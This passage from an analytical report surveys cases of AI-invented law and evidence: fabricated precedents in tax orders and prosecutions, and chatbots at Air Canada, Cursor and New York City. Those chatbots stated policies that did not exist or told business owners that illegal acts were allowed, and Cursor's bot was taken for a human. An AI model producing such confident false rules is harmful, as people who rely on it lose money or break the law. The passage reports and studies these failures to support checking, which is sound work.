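- check every judgment, statute, rule, circular and notification that the tool supplies against a primary official source before citing it;
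- confirm that each judgment is still good law;
- find and reproduce the original paragraph wherever the tool has paraphrased a court's reasoning;
- give reasons for rejecting any decision that the taxpayer cites.

The court wrote these steps into its ruling and warned that violating them would be contempt of court. Reproducing the original paragraph is probably the most useful step, because an officer cannot do it without opening the judgment. It would have prevented the citation of *Aarbee*, and the other two precedents would at least have looked out of place. But the instructions went only to the state's tax officers and would not have covered the central officer in *Marhabba*. The reported steps also don't include the advance notice that the Bombay court required for KMG, so a taxpayer may still first see a precedent in the final order.

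### Israel v. Mahajneh: an invented law on seized computers

Police in Israel cited a nonexistent statute to keep a suspect's phone. Ibrahim Mahajneh had agreed that they could hold it until 2026, but two months later he asked for it back because, he said, his store had been robbed and he could not get into its security system without the phone. The police agreed and then changed their minds, according to Ynetnews' *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case*. Mahajneh's lawyer, Tamir Kalderon, went to the magistrate's court in Hadera, and the police cited two legal clauses in their written response.

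Kalderon could not find either clause and told Judge Ehud Kaplan that he suspected they came from ChatGPT. The police representative withdrew the response and called it a good-faith mistake. Kaplan searched for the wording online and found nothing. In his May 2025 ruling, quoted by Israel National News, he wrote that if the police had known about the error, they should have told the court before the hearing.

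Charlotin records the invention as a provision defining an "institutional computer". Twill (2025) reports in *Embarrassing* that it supposedly came from a "Criminal Procedure Law (Enforcement Powers, Search and Seizure of Computers)". An invented statute is easier to expose than an invented court decision, because a country publishes all its statutes but not all its judgments.

Even without the invented law, Mahajneh got only part of what he wanted. Kaplan told him to give the police an empty phone so they could copy the contents of the seized one onto it. Kaplan imposed no sanction. In August 2025 Menachem Finkelstein, a retired judge who handles complaints about the state's representatives in court, upheld a complaint about the police response. By then the police had sent guidelines on AI to all their investigators.

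### The Crown Prosecution Service and R v J

In November 2026 British newspapers and legal websites reported that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. According to the judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, which Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes, the imaginary case had first appeared months earlier, in the CPS's internal record of why it was prosecuting a child.

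The boy was 11 at the time of the alleged offense and is now 14. The CPS decided to charge him in October 2025, and his solicitors asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, decided to continue the prosecution. Her written record referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers did not receive the record until 7 October, 13 days before the High Court hearing, and then found that *R v J* does not exist.

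Dhillon said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in *JTB* either, and that they were wrong in law. The judges called Dhillon's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the boy's barrister accepted that what mattered was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. She also accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. They dismissed the challenge on 29 October.

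*R v J* was therefore an invented authority for principles the court considered sound. The judges' approach resembles the one Justice Tilhari took in Andhra Pradesh, and it is easier to defend here because the prosecutor's decision does not settle the boy's guilt, which the youth court still has to try.

The judgment does not mention AI. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian understands that *R v J* came from an AI summary in internet search results, and the CPS confirmed only that the error arose from online research. The CPS has a policy against using AI to make legal decisions, but such a policy may do little about search summaries, because people who see one may not think they are using AI.

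It was the second such case for the CPS that year. In an extradition appeal, the CPS included two invented cases in its grounds of opposition, and a junior barrister copied them into another document, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). Nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to allow the appeal, but they came to light before the full hearing. The CPS blamed a failure to check and called it an "isolated incident", Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports. *R v J* had already been in the boy's file for about three months when the press covered that ruling in July.

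### The burden of contesting an official order

The lawyers in *Mata* could only ask a judge to accept their invented law, and even the Georgia prosecutor needed a judge's signature. The KMG assessment took effect without a judge, and the department demanded payment and began penalty proceedings the same day. Faiz likewise lost its registration and argued about it afterward. The Israeli police and the CPS had to answer to a court, but by then the police had the phone and the boy was facing trial.

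The person affected has to notice that the law was invented and then pay to challenge it. Suppose a tax office demands 50,000 rupees based on an invented precedent, and a lawyer would charge 60,000 to fight it. If courts do not award costs, paying the demand is cheaper even for a taxpayer who is certain to win. KMG had about 248 million rupees of added income in dispute, so its lawyers' fees were easier to justify.

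A British Columbia tribunal dealt with the same imbalance in *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises*, a private dispute that Charlotin lists. It awarded C$500 to a company whose owner had wasted time on four invented cases cited by the other side. The tribunal reasoned that a model produces such citations quickly, while the opponent needs far longer to check them. Similar awards against tax offices would help people who contest an order and give the offices a reason to check their citations.

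In California, a petition alleges that a deputy district attorney and her supervisor pressed a public defender to withdraw a request for sanctions over the prosecution's false citations. According to the Daily Journal, the supervisor allegedly suggested that the defender might face discipline for filing it. The district attorney admitted to citation errors but denied citing multiple fake cases.

Nobody knows how many people have obeyed an official order based on invented law. A taxpayer who pays without contesting the order never appears in Charlotin's database. British counts have the same gap. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, but the Bureau searched only published judgments. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*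 (Lee, 2026) listed 100 confirmed and suspected cases by late October. Lee told the Guardian that these might be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower-court decisions are never published.

The known cases suggest why these counts are incomplete. Faiz had already lost twice, and if it had given up in May, *Aarbee* would probably never have become public. The boy's lawyers saw the CPS record only because they had sued, and most defendants never do. The known cases can't show how often official orders rely on invented law, because people with lawyers and a lot at stake are the most likely to discover it.

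A tax department could estimate what share of its past orders cite invented decisions by looking up every precedent in a random sample of them. If 300 sampled orders contained no invented decisions, the department could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its past orders contain one. The Bombay court did not ask for such a review, and the reported Gujarat instructions cover only how officers should write new orders.

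## Chatbots that stated rules for Air Canada, Cursor and New York City

Chatbots also state rules directly to the public, with no lawyer, judge or official in between. Air Canada, the software company Cursor and New York City each ran a bot that stated rules nobody had made. A customer who asks a company's bot about the company's policy has more reason to trust the answer than Schwartz had to trust ChatGPT on federal law, because the company sets that policy. Only Air Canada's bot led to a ruling on who should bear the loss.

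### The 90-day rule in Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", according to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but the policy on that page excluded requests made after the trip.

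Relying on this answer, Moffatt paid C$794.98 for a flight the next day and later C$845.38 for a return flight on 18 November. An airline employee had also told Moffatt by phone on the first day that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply.

Moffatt asked for the refund on 17 November and sent the airline the screenshot in February. A representative admitted that the bot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot. Moffatt then took the claim to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had first asked for the refund a day before the return flight, so the request may have been in time for that ticket even under the page's wording, but the tribunal did not address this in its ruling.

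Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which covers losses from relying on a careless false statement. A claimant has to prove five things. The first is a duty of care, which Rivers found in the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer. The second is that the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The bot's answer contradicted the airline's page, and the airline's representative had called the answer misleading. The third is negligence, and Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the bot accurate.

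Moffatt also had to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another, or why they should trust that page more than the bot. Finally, Moffatt had to show that the reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, since Moffatt had looked into the discount before booking and then sought the refund as the bot had described.

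Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In the best-known passage of the ruling, Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" calling the bot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The description of the bot as a separate entity is his reading of the argument, and the airline may never have put it that way. He rejected the argument because the bot was part of the airline's website. Comparing the bot to a human agent would probably not have helped Air Canada either, since companies are generally liable for what their employees tell customers.

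Rivers said least about negligence, and he described nothing that Air Canada did or failed to do when it built and tested the bot. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law professor Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analyzed the problem "only rather superficially". The lack of detail about negligence made little difference here because the airline offered no evidence that it had been careful. It could matter a great deal if a company had tested its bot on thousands of questions and could show that wrong answers were rare.

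Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not file the relevant pages. Rivers therefore did not decide whether a company could protect itself with a clause in its terms.

### Whether Air Canada's bot was a generative model

Nobody has established that Air Canada's bot used a generative model. The airline did not tell the tribunal how the bot worked, and the chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many customer service bots at the time chose from answers that employees had written. Such a bot could have given the same wrong answer if an employee had misunderstood the policy or failed to update the text. The lawyer Sookman (2024) described the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on "pre-programmed" automated tools.

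The case is therefore poor evidence of how often AI systems invent rules, although PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) used it as the leading example of a chatbot fabricating a policy. The ruling's value as a precedent on liability does not depend on the technology, since Rivers wrote that it made no difference whether the information came from "a static page or a chatbot".

### How Rivers calculated C$650.88

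Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misleading answer. He subtracted the price of the same flights at the bereavement fare from what Moffatt had paid. Air Canada was in the best position to know that fare but gave no figure, so he accepted the C$380 that Moffatt had heard on the phone. He added to that figure the fixed charges and sales tax that a discounted ticket would also have carried.

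| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | C$794.98 | C$845.38 | C$1,640.36 |
| Bereavement fare | C$380.00 | C$380.00 | C$760.00 |
| Fixed charges | C$62.12 | C$67.12 | C$129.24 |
| Sales tax on the discounted ticket | C$22.11 | C$58.13 | C$80.24 |
| Discounted price | C$464.23 | C$505.25 | C$969.48 |
| Difference | C$330.75 | C$340.13 | C$670.88 |

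Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, which was C$20 less than his own figures supported, because he made two mistakes in addition. He gave the discounted price of the first flight as C$474.23, which was C$10 too high, and the total Moffatt had paid as C$1,630.36, which was C$10 too low. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The award came close to enforcing the bot's invented rule, since Moffatt received roughly the discount described in the bot's answer. But the award can also be justified without that rule, because if the bot had given the correct deadline, Moffatt could have applied before flying and would presumably have paid the lower fare.

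### Cursor's one-device policy

Cursor sells an editor that generates and corrects computer code. In April 2025 some of its users found that logging in on one computer ended their session on another. One of them, BrokenToasterOven on Reddit, emailed the company and quickly received a reply from a bot named "Sam". According to ccstartup (2025), which reposted an Ars Technica report, the reply described "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such policy.

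The user did not suspect this and posted about the exchange on Reddit, where others took it as official confirmation of a new policy. Programmers often work on several machines, and some soon said they were canceling their subscriptions over the supposed restriction. dev.ua reports that three hours later a Cursor representative replied on Reddit that the company had no such policy and that an AI support bot had given an incorrect answer. Cofounder Michael Truell later apologized. Fortune also mentions complaints about a lack of transparency, but the reports do not give the number of customers who left.

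The logouts were real. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which draws on a report in The Register, attributes them to a fault in how the software managed sessions. Users who doubted the one-device policy could not tell it from a bug with the most obvious test, because logging in on a second machine would have logged them out of the first in either case.

Checking Cursor's published terms for the policy would have been a better test, but still an imperfect one, because a company can change its policy overnight and announce it late, which a legislature can't easily do with a statute. The restriction was also plausible for a software company. In *A Lesson on the risks of AI chatbots*, the blogger Harrison pointed out that Microsoft Office and Netflix also limit devices, and that Cursor had recently made several unpopular decisions.

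Calling the logouts a policy also hurt Cursor more than calling them a bug would have, because customers may wait for a bug to be fixed but have a reason to leave over a deliberate restriction. The company lost subscribers over a rule it had never made and would not have wanted.

From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This helps customers who doubt an answer and know that a bot gave it. BrokenToasterOven thought Sam was a person and so had no reason to ask for one. Moffatt did speak to a person, but the call apparently did not cover the deadline.

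### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in the fall of 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to provide "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". On 29 March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published tests in which the chatbot said owners could do things that were illegal.

The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city's chatbot said businesses could take workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first is illegal, and the second is illegal except in rare cases. The chatbot also answered, "Yes, you can make your store cashless in New York City", as quoted in Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out ‘dangerously inaccurate’ information*, although the city had banned cashless stores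 in 2020. A false permission is also an invented rule, and it may be more dangerous than a false prohibition, because an owner who believes a false prohibition at least stays within the law.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online, the Associated Press reported days after the tests appeared (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). Adams promised to fix the problems, and his chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to the early days of the online map service MapQuest. Earlier that month, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, had mentioned the Air Canada case on a panel and said, "That can't happen to government."

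The city added a warning not to use the answers as legal or professional advice, but the bot still said yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. The reporters also asked it twice, in the same words, whether tenants could withhold rent over missing repairs. Both answers differed sharply from the flat "no" a tenant lawyer had received. An owner who checked an answer by asking again might have received a different rule.

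The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, examined the bot the following year. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) found that users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The city replied that only about 2.25% of all answers drew negative feedback, but this counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure, 71% of rated answers, may overstate dissatisfaction because dissatisfied people may be more likely to leave a rating, and neither percentage measures accuracy.

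The city also claimed that over 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 from the number of questions asked and got 84.8% to 92.7%. They did not regrade the answers for this calculation, so it still depends on the city's judgment of which were right.

Most of the failures the auditors describe are refusals or inconsistent replies, not false claims that something is allowed. For example, when the auditors asked about business trash, the bot first replied that it had no information, then answered in detail when they repeated the question. After the 2024 tests, the city appeared to have limited the questions the bot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The limits may have made the bot safer as well as less useful, but the auditors do not report asking again about tips or cash.

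Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Its page now carries a notice that the test has ended and directs visitors to the city's main website.

No business is publicly known to have followed the New York City chatbot's illegal advice. The Markup wrote only that the answers would lead to illegal behavior "if followed", and Nieman Lab used the same condition. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody followed the advice. Owners who kept their workers' tips because of the bot could not complain about it without admitting that they broke the law, and the workers would probably never learn where the idea came from.

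### When a company has to pay

*Moffatt* remains the usual starting point for claims against companies, although a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) uses the case to discuss the position in South Africa.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked an AI app about a university, and the app described a campus that does not exist. When Liang presented evidence of the error, the app generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, Sixth Tone reports. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Chinese courts now hold a provider liable for an inaccurate answer only if the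 provider was at fault, and they do not treat a promise generated by an AI system as the provider's own.

Rivers and the Hangzhou court both denied that a chatbot is a legal person. Rivers concluded that the company behind the bot was responsible for its answer, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the bot could not make a promise for anyone. The results conflict less than they seem to, because *Moffatt* was not about a binding promise either. Rivers awarded damages for carelessness, and the Hangzhou approach would also allow a claim against a careless provider. Air Canada could also easily have checked its bot's answer about its own fares, whereas the developer in Hangzhou could hardly check every answer about every university.

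Some companies refuse to honor their chatbots' offers. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. A customer in that position would probably have to argue that the offer had become a contract. Moffatt's claim was different because Air Canada's chatbot had misstated an existing policy rather than proposed a new deal.

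### Why a government usually does not pay

People who rely on a government's wrong advice are in a weaker position. In *Automated Agencies* (2023), Blank and Osofsky studied the automated tools that US federal agencies use to explain the law and interviewed the officials responsible for them. One tool, the immigration service's Emma, had responded to more than 35 million inquiries. The officials all agreed that users could not legally rely on the answers, and some believed that users did not rely on them in practice. One official thought the content could never be inaccurate because the agency had approved all of it.

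Courts mostly agree with the officials on the law. In *Miller v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court held that an unclear or inaccurate publication from the tax agency "does not help the taxpayer". Only statutes, regulations and court decisions bind the agency.

*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses an example from a book by Blank and Osofsky. An employee asks the tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant whether the cost of an MBA is deductible. The tool's answer suggests that it is, then adds at the end that employees can no longer deduct educational expenses. An employee who enrolls because of the first part still cannot take the deduction. If the employee claims it anyway, the agency can demand the tax with interest and possibly a penalty. Relying on the tool may help the employee show good faith and avoid the penalty, but does not guarantee it.

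An answer that is too strict can also cost the user money. Someone who pays tax on a scholarship because of the tool's answer, and later learns that the scholarship was exempt, gets no extra time to correct the return. The agency has no reason to challenge a person who paid too much, so no one may ever notice the mistake. People who can afford a lawyer are less likely to depend on such a tool.

The federal tools that Blank and Osofsky describe mostly give approved text or follow a fixed series of questions. Their errors come largely from leaving out exceptions, not from inventing law. New York City used generative AI for legal guidance, which Cauble notes that agencies have avoided because its answers might depart from the law.

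A good reason not to make a government's wrong answer binding is that it could harm people who never asked the question. When Air Canada honors a discount it never offered, it gives up its own money. If New York's answer about tips had bound everyone, employers could have kept money that belonged to workers who had never used the bot, and a city agency could have changed the law by accident.

This reason does not justify punishing the person who believed the answer. Blank and Osofsky propose that people who reasonably relied on an agency's tool should have a defense against penalties. A New York employer who kept $5,000 in tips on the bot's advice would then still have to repay the workers but could avoid a fine. This seems fair, because the workers lose nothing and the employer pays only what was owed.

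Blank and Osofsky would go further and let users hold an agency to general statements that it gives everyone in the same words, unless those statements conflict with formal law. They would not extend this to answers that depend on what the user enters, partly because users could enter false information to get a favorable result. Cauble doubts that this distinction works for the tax assistant, because the agency wrote every question and possible answer and can therefore predict what each user will see. An agency could not predict a generative bot's answers in this way, which makes it less willing to stand behind them and gives users more need for protection.

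Any of these remedies requires proof of what the bot answered. Moffatt had a screenshot. None of the agencies that Blank and Osofsky interviewed kept a public archive of past answers, and most of the agencies' tools offered no way to save a conversation. Blank and Osofsky recommend that every agency let users download a dated copy. A bot like New York's could give different answers to the same question, so an archive of approved text would not prove what it told a particular user, and the user's own copy might be the only evidence outside the agency.

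## Real policies supported by invented evidence

Police forces and governments have also used invented facts to support real decisions. These bodies had the power to make those decisions, so exposing the false evidence did not automatically undo them. One example, a report on Australian welfare penalties, is a mixed case because it cited nonexistent academic works and also included an invented quotation from a judge.

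### The match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham

On 6 November 2025 the football club Aston Villa hosted the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, England, but Maccabi's supporters could not attend. West Midlands Police had classified the match as high risk in its advice to the city's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the safety of large events. The police report mentioned a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham on 9 November 2023.

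That match never took place. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told a parliamentary committee that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, according to The Jewish Chronicle. Asking London's Metropolitan Police how Maccabi's supporters had behaved there would have exposed the error, and Lord Mann said he would have expected the force to do so.

In January 2026, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the West Ham match came from a Google search and denied that his force had used AI. Later that month, he admitted that it came from the chatbot Microsoft Copilot, as Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports. The police inspectorate found eight inaccuracies in the force's report, according to The National (2026). One was the West Ham match, and another was an inflated number of Dutch police officers at a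 2024 Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The Amsterdam errors probably mattered more, because that match did take place and supporters had clashed with local people.

The force seems to have favored the ban before it had the evidence. Leaked minutes quoted in Jewish News' *West Midlands Police ‘fabricated evidence’ to ban Maccabi supporters* suggest that the police first supported it on an officer's "professional judgment" and "in the absence of intelligence". They turned to Amsterdam for evidence afterward. According to the Home Secretary, quoted by theScore, the inspectorate similarly found that the force "sought only the evidence to support their desired position". A House of Commons committee also found "confirmation bias", according to LBC.

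Deleting the West Ham match from the report would therefore almost certainly not have changed the decision, and by the time Mann spoke, it was too late to let the supporters in. Jewish News' *Ex-police chief and three other officers under investigation* reports that Guildford, who has since left the police force, faces an investigation for gross misconduct.

### South Africa withdrew its policy and Newfoundland kept its own

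South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and invited comments until 10 June. The Cabinet had already approved it, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious (ITWeb, 2026). At least 10% of the draft's academic references were invented, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026).

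South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft AI policy on 26 April. He thought the most plausible explanation for its fake sources was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. In a statement quoted in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), he called this "not a mere technical issue" and said it had damaged the draft's credibility. He did not say that any of the draft's proposals were wrong. A formal notice dated 12 June, two days after the comment period would have ended, withdrew the whole document.

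Malatsi could probably have corrected the reference list and let the consultation continue. Withdrawing the draft was still reasonable, because people cannot comment usefully on a proposal if they don't know whether the research behind it exists. Withdrawal also did fairly little harm, mainly delay, because a draft binds nobody and the government can propose the same measures again with real sources.

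On 28 August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools with 110 recommendations (Government of Newfoundland and Labrador, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public*, 2025). Two weeks later, the broadcaster CBC reported that the plan cited at least 15 journal articles and documents that do not exist (excerpted in Price, *Newfoundland's 10-year Education Action Plan Cites Sources That Don't Exist*, 2025).

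One citation was to *Schoolyard Games*, supposedly a 2008 film from Canada's National Film Board. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) explains that the film is a made-up example from a University of Victoria style guide, used to show students how to format a citation. A quick web search for the title might have seemed to confirm that the film existed. To discover the mistake, someone would have had to open the guide or look for the film itself.

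Bernard Davis, then the education minister, said the false citations did not affect the plan's credibility because they made up only about 3% of its roughly 450 sources. The plan's two leaders said they were updating it. The education department later attributed the citations to AI and called them "unacceptable", and the government promised a corrected version in the new year, according to The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government*. The government did not withdraw the recommendations.

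The 3% figure is a poor measure of the damage because it gives every source equal weight. An imaginary film about playgrounds may support nothing important, but one false source about a real policy choice could do more harm than 15 like that. A second report in the same province, a health staffing plan by the consulting firm Deloitte, cited a nonexistent paper on the cost-effectiveness of recruiting health workers locally, according to CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use*. That paper supposedly compared local recruitment with recruitment from overseas, a choice the province has to make.

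### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties

Deloitte had the same problem earlier in Australia. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the firm for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that penalizes unemployed people who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. DEWR wanted to know whether the system's software followed the law, so Deloitte's final report of 4 July 2025 was partly a legal audit.

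DEWR staff looked at the footnotes before publication. Emails released by DEWR (2025) include a list of 12 formatting problems that an official sent Deloitte on 1 July, mostly broken links and missing page numbers. None of the 12 concerned whether a source existed. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law academic, noticed the invented sources after publication because he had never heard of one of the books and its title "sounded preposterous", as he told 1News' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). DEWR checked the citations one by one only after the Australian Financial Review sent it questions on 22 August.

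| Cited in Deloitte's report | What exists |
|---|---|
| A 2021 book by Lisa Burton Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink | No such book |
| A 2012 article by Carolyn Adams on social security | No such article |
| A 2024 article by Terry Carney on automated compliance | An article by Carney with a different title, in the same issue of the journal |
| Sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act | No such sections |
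| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato v Commonwealth* | No such quotation or paragraphs |
| A 2021 Federal Court reference number for *Amato* | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case |

In a letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said its team had used AI tools at the end of the project for two "publishing related tasks". The team used them to shorten an existing summary of *Amato* and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, it gave the tools its full list of sources and a style guide. Staff reviewed the output but missed some of the errors. If this account is right, even people who use AI only for tidying up need to check the result against the originals.

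The account fits some of the errors better than others. Carney's article looks like a real source that a tool had garbled, and Deloitte could restore the right title. But Deloitte replaced Adams's article on social security with one she had written on the structure of the information commissioner's office, which is a strange substitute if the team had originally read a relevant article. Rudge noticed that the corrected report sometimes replaced one false reference with five or more new ones. According to NDTV's *Deloitte to repay Australian government after AI errors found in official report*, he concluded that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

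DEWR (2025) also released a letter in which the department demanded that Deloitte return the final payment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. The department complained that Deloitte had apologized for the errors without telling it that AI had caused them. Deloitte issued a corrected report on 26 September and said the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. DEWR described the changes as "a small number of corrections". According to Karp's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025), academics soon found new citation errors, along with citations of real works that had little to do with welfare compliance. In a letter to the department on 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive apologized and admitted that the firm had not followed its review procedures (Deloitte, 2025). The report needed a further correction in February 2026, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*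 (2025) still presents it as a source of recommendations.

Deloitte's claim that the findings stand is plausible for the technical part of the review. Many of the footnotes refer to interviews and internal documents, and the team also analyzed the system's code. None of that evidence depends on a book about Centrelink. The claim is harder to accept for the legal part.

### The invented quotation from Amato

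*Amato* was a real and important case. Deanna Amato challenged a debt of A$2,754 that the government claimed from her under "robodebt", an automated scheme that estimated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared the debt unlawful. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019) reports that the court found "no material before the decision-maker capable of supporting the conclusion" that she owed anything.

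Deloitte's report attributed two sentences to the judge, whose name it misspelled. The first, which is close to what the court found, put the burden on the decision-maker to be satisfied, on the evidence, that a debt was owed. According to the second, officials may not reduce a person's statutory entitlements based on an unsupported assumption. *Amato* concerned a debt, whereas the system Deloitte was reviewing could stop people's current payments. The invented second sentence therefore fitted the report's subject better than the real decision did, and it made an argument by analogy look like something a court had already said.

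The real decision is also less authoritative than the quotation suggests. The government had conceded the case, and the court made orders that both sides had agreed to, according to *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) by Victoria Legal Aid, which represented Amato. Rudge considered the misquotation worse than the false academic references because it was "about misstating the law to the Australian government". He was right to treat it differently, because a department that believed the quotation would have thought the law restricted it more than *Amato* alone established, and correcting a footnote would not have told it what the actual limits were.

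Deloitte rewrote its summary of *Amato*. Sources other than Deloitte also support the broader conclusion that the penalty system had legal faults. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that agencies had unlawfully canceled people's payments under the system, as Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports. In a briefing, DEWR noted that the Ombudsman's findings shared themes with Deloitte's recommendations, including the system's poor fit with the legislation. The department had told the Ombudsman of the problems about a month before hiring Deloitte. It paused parts of the system and planned to restart them in stages from 26 October 2026 if testing succeeded, according to People Matters.

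### What remains after the false source is gone

If a school board bans phones and cites a study that does not exist, the ban remains in force after somebody deletes the citation, because the board has the power to make school rules. If the board instead tells pupils that a nonexistent state law bans phones, deleting that claim removes the only reason the board gave for the ban. The board may be able to impose its own ban, but it would have to decide to do so, and parents could then hold it responsible.

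When a law is missing, judges usually have less freedom than a school board to substitute their own choice. In *Payne*, only invented quotations supported the prosecutor's rule about jury instructions, so a court would need a real case before it could apply that rule. In the Quebec arbitration, a real Court of Appeal decision pointed toward the same conclusion as the invented ones, so another arbitrator could lawfully reach that conclusion. *Amato* falls between the two, because the real orders support the first invented sentence much better than the second.

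Removing invented evidence can also undo a decision when an official's power depends on the facts, as in the real *Amato* case. A government may adopt a ten-year education plan on thin evidence, but it may not collect a debt that nobody owes. The exclusion of Maccabi's supporters was more like the debt, because it was justified by the risk at one particular match. Supporters who had challenged it in time could have argued that the police had the facts wrong, but they might still have lost, since the police could point to real disorder in Amsterdam.

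When a court sets aside an order because of invented precedents, somebody has to decide the question again, but a ministry can correct a reference list without reconsidering its policy, even if the invented study was its best argument. Rudge called the academic works in Deloitte's report "tokens of legitimacy", meaning that they had been cited without being read. If he is right, removing them does not weaken the support for the recommendations, but readers had thought that support was stronger than it was. A useful correction would list the claims that rested on each false source and give the evidence that now supports them, or drop the claims that have none.

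## How an invented rule passes from one reader to the next

Several people usually have a chance to look up an invented rule before it does any harm. For each of 14 cases, the table shows who had a reason to check the rule and who did. Times run from the first document or answer that contained the rule until someone identified it as invented.

| Case | Who introduced it | Kind | Who acted on it | Who had a motive to check | Who caught it, and when |
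|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Passenger's lawyers, using ChatGPT | Invented cases | Nobody | The airline | The airline's lawyers, 2 weeks |
| *Payne* | A prosecutor, using AI tools | Invented cases and quotations, misattributed cases | Trial judge | The defendant | Georgia's Supreme Court, 10½ months |
| *Lacey* | Plaintiff's lawyers, using AI | Invented cases and quotations | Nobody, narrowly | The insurer | The special master, before he ruled |
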